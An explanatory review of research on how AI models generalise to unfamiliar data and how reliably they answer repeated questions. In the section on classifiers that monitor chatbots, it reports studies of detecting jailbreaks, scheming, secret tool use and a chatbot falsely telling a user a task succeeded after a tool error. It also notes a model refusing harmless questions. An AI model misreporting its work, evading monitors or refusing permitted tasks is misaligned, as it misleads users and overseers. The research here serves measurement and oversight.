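Some knowledge carries over between styles. A model trained on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs might recognise a sketch of a dog by combining the two. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that CLIP can do this, but only weakly, and that it performs worse than models trained on the relevant objects in the test's style.

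These experiments change what a good score on sketches means. A sketch test measures how a model trained on ImageNet performs on unfamiliar data, but sketches are a familiar style to a model trained on the web, so the test doesn't reveal that model's failures on styles absent from the web. For example, OpenAI's announcement reported that CLIP could read many kinds of text in images but recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test on which people score 99.75%. OpenAI attributed this to poor generalisation to images that the training data did not cover.

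### How many examples a concept needs

Even within a familiar style, some objects appear much less often than others. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared the accuracy of CLIP-like models on individual concepts with the number of times each concept appeared in the training data. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the frequency was multiplied by a fixed factor:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

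Steady gains in accuracy on a concept therefore took exponentially more examples. Models were much less accurate, on average, on concepts that never appeared in training. Smith and colleagues found a similar relationship between the frequency of a topic and the recall of scholarly references.

The formula implies that collecting more data with the same mix of concepts raises accuracy on rare and common concepts equally. Suppose that b is 10 points, and that a model gets 40% on a concept with 100 training images and 60% on one with 10,000. Ten times as much data would add 10 points to both, so the difference would stay at 20. Raising the rare concept to 60% would take 100 times the data, which is 40 billion images if the dataset started with 400 million. A developer could also reach 60% by adding 9,900 images of the rare concept.

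That comparison assumes that frequency itself causes the higher accuracy. Common concepts may also be easier to recognise, for example because they vary less between pictures, in which case extra pictures would help less. Still, the experiment that swapped renditions into the training set supports a causal reading, since it changed only the mix of images and accuracy on renditions more than doubled. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Common concepts will reach that limit first, and rare ones will then catch up.

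### Distortions that the web does not contain

*LAION-C* (2025) provides the best evidence that web-trained models can cope with data that is new to them. It uses image distortions designed for the test, because web images already include common ones such as blur. The best models matched or outperformed students tested in a psychophysics laboratory.

This result is hard to explain by familiarity with the test, and it counts against the strongest version of Marcus's claim, that neural networks break down whenever inputs are far enough from their training set. But an earlier paper, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard ImageNet models except on natural shifts.

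LAION-C and the rendition experiments test different abilities, so their results are compatible. A distorted photograph still shows a familiar kind of object in a familiar style, but some of the information is damaged or hidden. A model trained on a very large number of photographs may need less of that information to guess correctly. A drawing leaves the object clear to a person but depicts it in a different style. People also find heavily distorted images difficult, so a model can match human accuracy on LAION-C and still make many errors. The LAION-C result concerns the best models, which differ from weaker ones in design and training as well as size, so it doesn't show how much of their success came from scale.

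### When the line fails or reverses

A model's ordinary score predicts its accuracy on shifted data only if the relationship between the two is stable, and for some shifts it isn't. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the fit dropped to an R² of 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images. Their theory suggests this is because ordinary noise adds variation in directions in which real images hardly vary, and classifiers with equal scores on clean images can differ in how much they rely on those directions.

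Models with better ordinary scores can even do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use some accidental detail of the example. Relying on such details may cause few errors on ordinary test data but many on data where the details vary differently. Learning a shortcut, such as a typical background in place of the object, can have a similar effect. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error for simple linear classifiers. Their result suggests that larger models could have the same problem, but doesn't estimate how often they do.

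The most worrying real example is Camelyon17, a collection of images of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. The task is to decide whether an image contains tumour tissue, and hospitals stain and scan their samples differently. Miller and colleagues trained a range of models and tested them on samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to about 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and neither did earlier training on ImageNet. A new hospital could not tell from the ordinary scores which of these models would work, so it would have to test them on its own samples.

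## Language and scientific models on unfamiliar tasks

A hospital that tests an image classifier on its own tissue samples knows that those samples were not in the training data. A chatbot user usually can't be sure that a question is new to the model, because the training text is vast and mostly unpublished, and may contain a close match. Even a truly new test doesn't stay new. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that developers would probably train the next generation of models on any new kind of failure that a benchmark revealed.

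Researchers therefore use substitutes. Some alter known problems, for example by changing the numbers or adding a clause, and check whether accuracy drops. Others invent rules that no textbook contains, as in ARC-AGI, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Others ask about events that happened after the training data ended, or train a model themselves and leave a whole category of examples out of its training data.

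Each substitute has a weakness. An altered problem may simply be harder than the original, and invented rules still involve familiar words and arithmetic. A model that gets a recent event wrong may lack a fact rather than the ability to generalise. Leaving a category out of the training data gives researchers the most control, but the category may be more familiar than it looks.

### Held-out materials

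*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 700 tests of this last kind. The models predicted the formation energy of crystals, which indicates how stable a material is. For each test, the researchers removed one group from the training data, such as every compound that contains magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and tested the model on that group.

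Most of the tests were easy. On a database of 146,000 materials, a neural network called ALIGNN scored an R² above 0.95 (1 is a perfect prediction) for 85% of the elements left out. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so for 68%. Both represent an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table, so they can apply what they have learned about neighbouring elements.

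The main exceptions were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the models' internal representations, which place materials close together if the model treats them as similar. They counted a test material as outside the training domain if few training materials lay near it. By this measure, 24% of the magnesium compounds were outside the domain, compared with 87% of the oxygen compounds. R² was close to 0 for the oxygen compounds outside the domain and above 0.9 for some of those inside.

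More data reduced errors on materials similar to the training data, as scaling laws predict, but often not on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues increased a training set from 10,000 to 1 million materials, the average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, although the error on ordinary test data kept falling. Increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 materials made already bad predictions for fluorine compounds worse. Longer training didn't help either. XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose.

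These results weaken some earlier claims that scale improves generalisation. A 2023 study trained models on crystals with up to four elements and presented their success on crystals with five or more as an ability that emerged with scale. Li and colleagues found that 92% of the more complex crystals lay inside the training domain, and that their model made smaller errors on them than on its ordinary test. Scale did help on this task, but by filling gaps between known examples. Most held-out groups also lie mostly inside the training domain, so an average over many of them will make scaling look more effective on unfamiliar data than it is.

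The study is also limited because the researchers varied the amount of data and training time but not the number of parameters. The boundary of the domain depends on the model's own representation and on a cut-off that the researchers chose, so a material outside the domain for one model might be inside it for another. The models could still rank hydrogen compounds to some extent because they overestimated the compounds' energy fairly consistently, and a simple correction based on a few known compounds might remove much of the error.

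### Larger models in chemistry

In *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?*, Lee and Dieng (2025) varied model size as well as the amount of training data. They trained networks on two collections of mostly stable molecules, the larger with about 836,000. Error on ordinary test molecules fell steadily with more data, and larger models generally did better. Lee and Dieng then had the models predict the energy of a hydrogen molecule, the simplest molecule, at different distances between its two atoms. No combination of model size and amount of data produced an energy curve with even the right shape. The predictions became roughly right only when the training data included stretched and compressed molecules.

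Lee and Dieng also tested large published models. Four of these were trained on more than 101 million structures, including molecules breaking apart, and the largest had 1.4 billion parameters. For these models, it is harder to object that stable molecules contain too little information about stretched bonds, however many are used in training. Yet the largest models couldn't reproduce the energy of two protons with no electrons. Coulomb's law gives this energy, which doubles when the distance between the protons is halved. Few chemists need that number, but the same law governs every molecule in the training data.

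Molecular weight is an even simpler case, because it is the sum of the weights of the atoms. *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* (2025) tested predictions for molecules whose weights fell outside the training range. Increasing the training set from 540 to 10,800 molecules cut the typical error from 53.8 to 6.59 units, but a further fifteenfold increase cut it only to 6.27.

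### Reasoning with invented rules

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether language models can combine familiar operations in new ways. They trained models from scratch on letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. One operation shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to carry out two operations in a row and to write down the intermediate step as a chain of thought.

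The models were always right on combinations from training. In the most informative test, the training data included every pair of operations except the letter shift done twice. On that pair, the models wrote the correct intermediate step every time but reached the correct final answer in only 0.01% of cases, because they continued with a combination they had learned. Those few successes were luck, because the letter shift and the operation the models used instead sometimes give the same result. Both turn ANAN into NANA, for example, and 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property.

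Grading only final answers can hide such a failure. In a related test, Zhao and colleagues trained models on the two operations in one order and asked for the other order. Every final answer was correct, because both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), but every intermediate step was wrong. With a third operation, whose order does matter, accuracy fell to zero.

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objected that the model in the paper's first version, with about 600,000 parameters, was too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. He also argued that the puzzles test computation rather than reasoning, because they never require a model to abandon one approach and try another. The current version partly addresses the first objection by including models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and fine-tuned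 versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion). Llama got 8.5% of the new combinations right and Qwen 0.01%. In general, larger models learned the familiar combinations faster but failed in the same way on new ones.

The narrow training data are now a more serious problem than model size. Training on only three combinations gives a model little evidence that operations can be combined freely, whereas ordinary pretraining text contains many kinds of combination. Some other tests used an operation that never appeared in training, so no learner could have inferred what it did. The models also learned new combinations quickly when these made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

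Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. With a probability of at least 95%,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(1.5/n)

Here B is the largest possible error, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how different the training and test distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). More data of the same kind shrinks only the last term. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so a high limit doesn't mean the model will fail. Once Δ reaches one half, the middle term alone is at least B, and the limit gives no information. This is the case for the new combinations, which never occur in training and therefore have a Δ of 1.

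### Frontier models in imaginary worlds

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested much larger models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on imaginary worlds with different physical laws. In one, force determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration (F = mv, not F = ma). Another follows Aristotle's physics, which models have encountered mainly as an example of error. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. The models received 10 to 12 everyday observations, such as a weight on a spring swinging 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. They had to work out the rules, restate them in usable form, make predictions and review their own work.

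Each model made five attempts per world. Together they passed 6 of 15 in the first world, 6 of 15 in the second and none in the third. One mistake before the review failed the whole attempt, and in the first two worlds a poorly organised list of rules did too. GPT-5.5 got the physics of the F = mv world right all five times but failed three attempts because its rules were poorly organised. With only 15 attempts per world, a score of 6 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 64%. Because Zhang didn't compare models of different sizes, the results can't show whether scale helps.

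In Decay World, none of the 60 numerical predictions went in the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Typically, the model had used real physics and treated energy as the quantity losing 1% per second. A spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so the swing would then shrink by only about 0.5% per second and still be about 6 cm after 100 seconds. That number looks plausible to anyone who doesn't redo the calculation. Across the three worlds, 30 attempts contained a physics error, and in 22 of them the model's own review reported no errors.

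### Altered school mathematics

The best-known test with altered problems is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They varied 100 school mathematics problems and found that adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. Many people took this as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

Later work makes the result look less general. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison with stricter statistics and found that, for five models, the effect of altering the problems disappeared under every prompt tested. It tested only older open-weight models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about current models.

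*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models largely coped with changes in format and wording but still did badly when they should have abstained, especially on questions with an impossible premise. This is consistent with the results on impossible programming requests. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changed the meaning of problems rather than just names and numbers. All 14 model settings, including those using OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from the GPT-5 series, did worse on the new versions. The drops were statistically significant but not necessarily large, and some of the new problems may be harder. Newer models therefore seem much less sensitive to surface details but still prone to answering questions that have no answer.

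### Classifiers that face new kinds of misbehaviour

Feng and colleagues studied detectors rather than the models that produce the errors. Developers often run a classifier alongside a chatbot to flag unsafe conversations. To create failures that were new to the classifiers, Feng and colleagues trained their own on about 85,000 conversations and excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour. They then set each classifier to flag 1% of safe, familiar conversations, and measured what share of the new failures it caught:

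| Kind of failure | Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 72% → 83% → 85% | 61% → 78% → 86% |
| Extreme flattery | 36% → 50% → 51% | 41% → 45% → 56% |
| Jailbreaks (tricks to bypass safety rules) | 27% → 46% → 50% | 12% → 27% → 32% |
| Scheming | 14% → 37% → 42% | 36% → 19% → 25% |
| Secret use of software tools | 0% → 3% → 3% | 0% → 0% → 0% |
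| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0% → 1% → 0% | 1% → 0% → 1% |
| Insecure code | 0% → 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% → 0% |
| Average of the seven | 21% → 31% → 33% | 22% → 24% → 28% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 29–40%, because their figures also include familiar kinds of failure. Larger classifiers did better on average in both families, but classifiers of every size missed almost everything in three of the seven categories. In one example, a chatbot tries to create a music playlist, receives an error message and tells the user that the playlist is ready. In the training data, such tool calls had always succeeded and been labelled "safe", so the classifier had apparently learned that tool calls are harmless.

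More varied training data might solve this problem. Feng and colleagues also tested this by adding six of the seven kinds of failure to the training data and testing the classifier on the seventh. The classifier could improve only because one of the six resembled the seventh, as the two kinds of deception about tools resemble each other. So they also trained six separate classifiers, each with one of the extra kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. If variety itself helps, a single classifier trained on all six kinds should do better than the six separate classifiers together.

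With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it did so clearly for scheming (82% against 58%) and secret tool use (41% against 24%). It made almost no difference for flattery, and jailbreak detection was worse (61% against 69%). Insecure code still went almost undetected, at 2%. The advantage for scheming appeared in all six models, while the other results varied.

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on data diversity alone. That seems right, but their comparison probably understates the value of diversity. Each of the six separate classifiers could wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single classifier had to stay at 1%. Adding the six other kinds of failure also raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average from 31% to 52%, whereas tripling the model's size raised it only to 33%. Much of the gain from diversity came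 from similarities between the kinds of failure, which a developer can't count on when the next failure is unlike the earlier ones.

### New mathematics

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zhang recounts that in May 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, and that nine outside mathematicians helped verify it.

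These results refute the claim that large models only repeat their training data, because neither the proof nor the counterexample existed for a model to copy. They also count against treating the letter puzzles as evidence of a general limit, because a long proof combines known steps in new ways, which Zhao and colleagues' models failed to do. Zhang argues that AI mathematics still takes place within a framework that people have supplied, including the problem and the standard for a correct answer. That is true of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge also guided the approach, although Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. But most human mathematicians also work within an inherited framework.

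A correct proof doesn't show how often the model fails on unfamiliar problems. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and Lean rejects every incorrect proof. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. On average, 99% of the attempts would still be wrong, and without Lean the user would have to find the correct ones. A chemist who asks a model about an unfamiliar hydrogen compound has no equivalent of Lean, and would need to check the answer by measuring the compound or calculating its energy with a slower method.

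## Repeated trials and failures too rare for a test to show

Most users can't check every answer, so they need the model to succeed each time they ask, whereas a mathematician with a program that checks proofs needs only one success in 500 attempts. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots were reliably accurate on many of the questions, but in a handful of cases their answers were inconsistent.

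### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that test the same skill, for example with different names or a different picture. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original.

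They collected six answers to each prompt from each of 18 models, which had no access to search or other tools. If c of the six answers are right, the scores are as follows:

- Single-attempt accuracy is c/6.
- The repeat score is the chance that four different answers, picked at random from the six, are all right. It is 1 if c = 6, 1/3 if c = 5, 1/15 if c = 4, and 0 if c is lower.
- The family score is the product of the repeat scores of the four prompts. It is the chance that 16 answers, four to each prompt, are all right.

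A single mistake among a family's 24 answers therefore lowers its single-attempt accuracy to 96% but its family score to 33%. The five best models were right on 96–98% of single attempts, but their family scores averaged 85.8%.

This drop is much smaller than it would be if every attempt had the same, independent chance of failing. A model with 97.8% accuracy would then get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The table compares this prediction with one that assumes only that failures on different prompts are independent, so failures may repeat on the same prompt. This second prediction is the average repeat score raised to the fourth power.

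| Model | Single attempt right | All 16 right, if all attempts were independent | All 16 right, if only prompts were independent | All 16 right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
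| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 6% | 34% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 14% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

Failures cluster strongly on individual prompts but only weakly within families of four closely related prompts. A model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again, yet it often gets the other three in the family right every time. Among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt. The models therefore rarely lack the skill altogether, and some detail of a particular picture or wording seems to cause the failure.

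Different models also tend to fail on the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three produced only 11 wrong answers in total. A faulty question would cause the same pattern, but Kelly and colleagues had checked this family by hand. They also had another model review the wrong answers, and it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. They did not review the answers that the automatic grader had accepted, so any wrong answers among those still count as correct.

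On average, about half of the shortfall in the family scores came from prompts that a model failed all six times. One attempt is enough to reveal such a failure, as long as the test includes the prompt. The other half came from prompts that a model sometimes got right. If a model fails a prompt one time in six, a test that tries it once will miss the failure 83% of the time.

The researchers selected prompts that had made at least one of several earlier models fail, so none of these figures is an error rate for everyday use. A single person working without a calculator solved 90.8% of the original prompts. At that rate, a person whose mistakes were independent would get 16 such questions in a row right about 21% of the time. But people's mistakes probably cluster too, and nobody tested them on repeated attempts, so the exam isn't evidence that people are more consistent than the best models.

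### Smaller models and pictures

Smaller, faster models did much worse. GPT-6 Luna gave a wrong answer on 25% of single attempts and GPT-6 Astra on 3%. This difference would nearly disappear in a test that counted any success as a pass. With four attempts at each of a family's four prompts, Luna would succeed at least once in 98.5% of families and Astra in all of them.

Some cheaper models were more consistent than more expensive ones. Gemini 4 Neon, from Google's middle tier, beat the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, behind the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.6%, largely because Opus refused some harmless questions. A model's tier is only a rough guide to its size. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* finds that in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size, but consistency often gets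 worse.

Errors in interpreting pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The nine best models had family scores of 83–97% on text-only prompts and 64–89% on prompts with pictures. Pictures accompany 58% of the prompts, and many of them are AI-generated, so the 73% would differ with another mix of questions.

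People and the models found different questions hard. On the full set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%). On the final set, the models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics. Users who judge a model by what they find easy may therefore trust it most on the tasks where it is least accurate.

More reasoning helped little with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. A model can recheck a calculation by writing out the steps, but writing more text may not help if it misread the picture.

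### Easy questions and older models

Failures on easy questions were already a concern in 2024, when Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared 32 models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*: ten of OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4, ten of Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The smallest had 350 million parameters, and the largest with a published size had 176 billion. The tests covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule, with 15 wordings for each. The difficulty ratings came from a survey of how hard people expected the questions to be.

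Zhou and colleagues sorted the answers into correct, wrong and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasions and text that didn't answer the question. Nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models shared their pretraining but differed in post-training, which helped separate the effects of the two.

Models trained with more computation gave more correct answers without giving fewer wrong ones, and in base models the share of wrong answers rose considerably. Wrong answers replaced avoidant ones, so the hallucination rate increased. Post-training also replaced avoidance with errors, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question.

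GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear progress on easy ones, and no LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Larger and post-trained models were less sensitive to wording, but at every level of difficulty some questions still got different answers when reworded.

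In a second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as hard. They rarely made this mistake on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

Deliberate abstention made up only a minority of the avoidance that disappeared. Early models often produced text that made no sense as an answer, which was useless but easier to recognize as wrong than the plausible errors that replaced it.

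Some of these findings still hold in current models, although the best models now get about 97% of single attempts right on easy prompts chosen to expose failures, far better than the LLaMA models did. All four people solved 86 of the original prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, but at least one of the 18 models failed at least once on 60 of those.

Zhou and colleagues also found that models made more errors on questions that people expected to be harder. In the newer exam, the types of question that people found hardest tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. Both results can be true because the exam contains only easy questions that had caused a model to fail. Across a wider range of difficulty, human expectations may still help predict model errors.

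Scaling evidently did not have to make models abstain less, since newer models such as gpt-5-thinking-mini and Gemini 4 Carbon often abstain when they lack an answer. But abstention is still rare on questions that look easy. In Humanity's First Exam, only 4% of wrong responses gave no definite answer. Claude models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The exam did not test whether people notice the errors, so it can't show whether the earlier finding about that still holds.

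### Errors that faulty questions hide

Some apparent failures come from faults in the test. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 families because of ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers and similar problems. Faulty questions can also conceal real failures, because when models reach about 95% on a benchmark, developers often attribute the remaining errors to bad questions and move on to a harder test.

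Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025) checked whether those remaining errors were real. They gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One contradictory word problem, for example, had ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty later.

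Faulty questions caused 77% of the apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and 48% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But every model still made mistakes on at least one of the 15 cleaned benchmarks. The best model, OpenAI's o1 at high reasoning effort, made none on ten of them and 23 across the other five.

Larger models from the same family did better. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 1.9% of the cleaned text questions wrong on average, and the 70-billion version got 4.0% wrong. These models are old, so their individual failures are weak evidence about current ones, but the comparison suggests that scale reduces errors on simple questions.

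Cleaning the benchmarks also exposed a weakness in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one problem, it correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738, although 737 is already a whole number. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number, a category few testers would think to check separately.

The method can't find a faulty question if every model agrees with the wrong reference answer. Some of the cleaned benchmarks also have as few as 100 questions, and Vendrow and colleagues caution that on such a small set, there may be little real difference between a model with no errors and one with a 1% error rate.

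### What a test without failures can prove

A simple calculation gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean test. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

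p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A model that makes no errors on 100 questions could still have a failure rate of up to 3%. After 1,000 trials without an error, the bound is 0.3%, or up to 30,000 failures in ten million uses. That figure is an upper limit, so the true number could be much lower or even zero.

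To lower the bound by a factor of ten, a tester needs ten times as many clean trials. The model also has to fail much less often than the bound allows to have a good chance of passing. If it fails once in 1,000 uses, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 95% chance, its failure rate would have to be about one in 58,000.

Comparing two models takes even more trials. The table shows how many each model needs for an 80% chance of confirming that the newer one fails half as often as the older one, at the usual 5% significance level.

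| Failure rate of the older model | Clean trials needed to rule out a rate this high | Trials per model to confirm a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | about 430 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 47,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 470,000 |

If each new model halves the failure rate, confirming each halving takes about twice as many trials as the one before. This is practical if a program can check the answers, but if a person has to spend a minute on each one, comparing two models at a failure rate of around 0.1% would take more than 1,500 hours. So the more scaling reduces failures, the harder it is to measure further reductions. The same arithmetic applies to the number of miles needed to show that a driverless car is safe.

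The rule of three assumes independent trials, but the clustering in Humanity's First Exam shows that repeated attempts at the same prompt aren't independent. Suppose 1,000 clean trials consist of ten attempts at each of 100 prompts. If every prompt either always fails or never does, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. Testing 1,000 different prompts once each gives a better bound on the overall failure rate, while repeating prompts is better for finding those that fail intermittently.

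The grader also has to catch every failure. If it misses half of them at random, 1,000 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. And the test questions have to be a fair sample of real use, because the bound doesn't apply to kinds of question the test leaves out.

### Forecasting failures that have not yet happened

Counting failures ignores how close a model came to failing. A prompt that gets a safe answer today might still produce a harmful one in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to forecast how a model will behave when many more people use it. Their method has four steps:

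1. For each test prompt, measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This takes many sampled answers or, if the behaviour is a specific piece of text, a direct calculation from the model's word probabilities.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above it.
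4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n would exceed, where n is the number of prompts expected in real use.

A straight line is a reasonable guess because, according to extreme value theory, the highest values from many distributions follow similar patterns. On this line, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in prompts.

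In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 produces a harmful answer with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who tried each of 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answers, but 100,000 prompts would probably include one that produces a harmful answer about 10% of the time.

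Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models with prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

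The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key piece of information. In that test, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

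Over many prompts, a failure can become likely even when each prompt carries little risk. If 10,000 prompts each have a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The method assumes that prompts in real use come from the same distribution as those in the test, which is doubtful when attackers adapt to a model or people find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts for only up to 1,000 times as many prompts as in the evaluation, while a popular chatbot may receive billions. They studied harmful answers and power-seeking choices, not hallucination. To forecast hallucination in the same way, a developer would need to know the right answer to every test question.

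Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can go wrong even when both sets of prompts come from the same distribution. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The error showed no trend with model size, so there is no sign in this range that larger models fail more predictably.

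One cause of such errors is a rare kind of prompt that the test misses. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. The highest scores in the test will come only from ordinary prompts, so a line fitted to them does not predict failures on the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that no forecasting method can solve this if a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

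One proposal is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. The experiments used only models of up to 8 billion parameters and mostly artificial tasks. The training also needed examples of the rare prompts, so it may not help with a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

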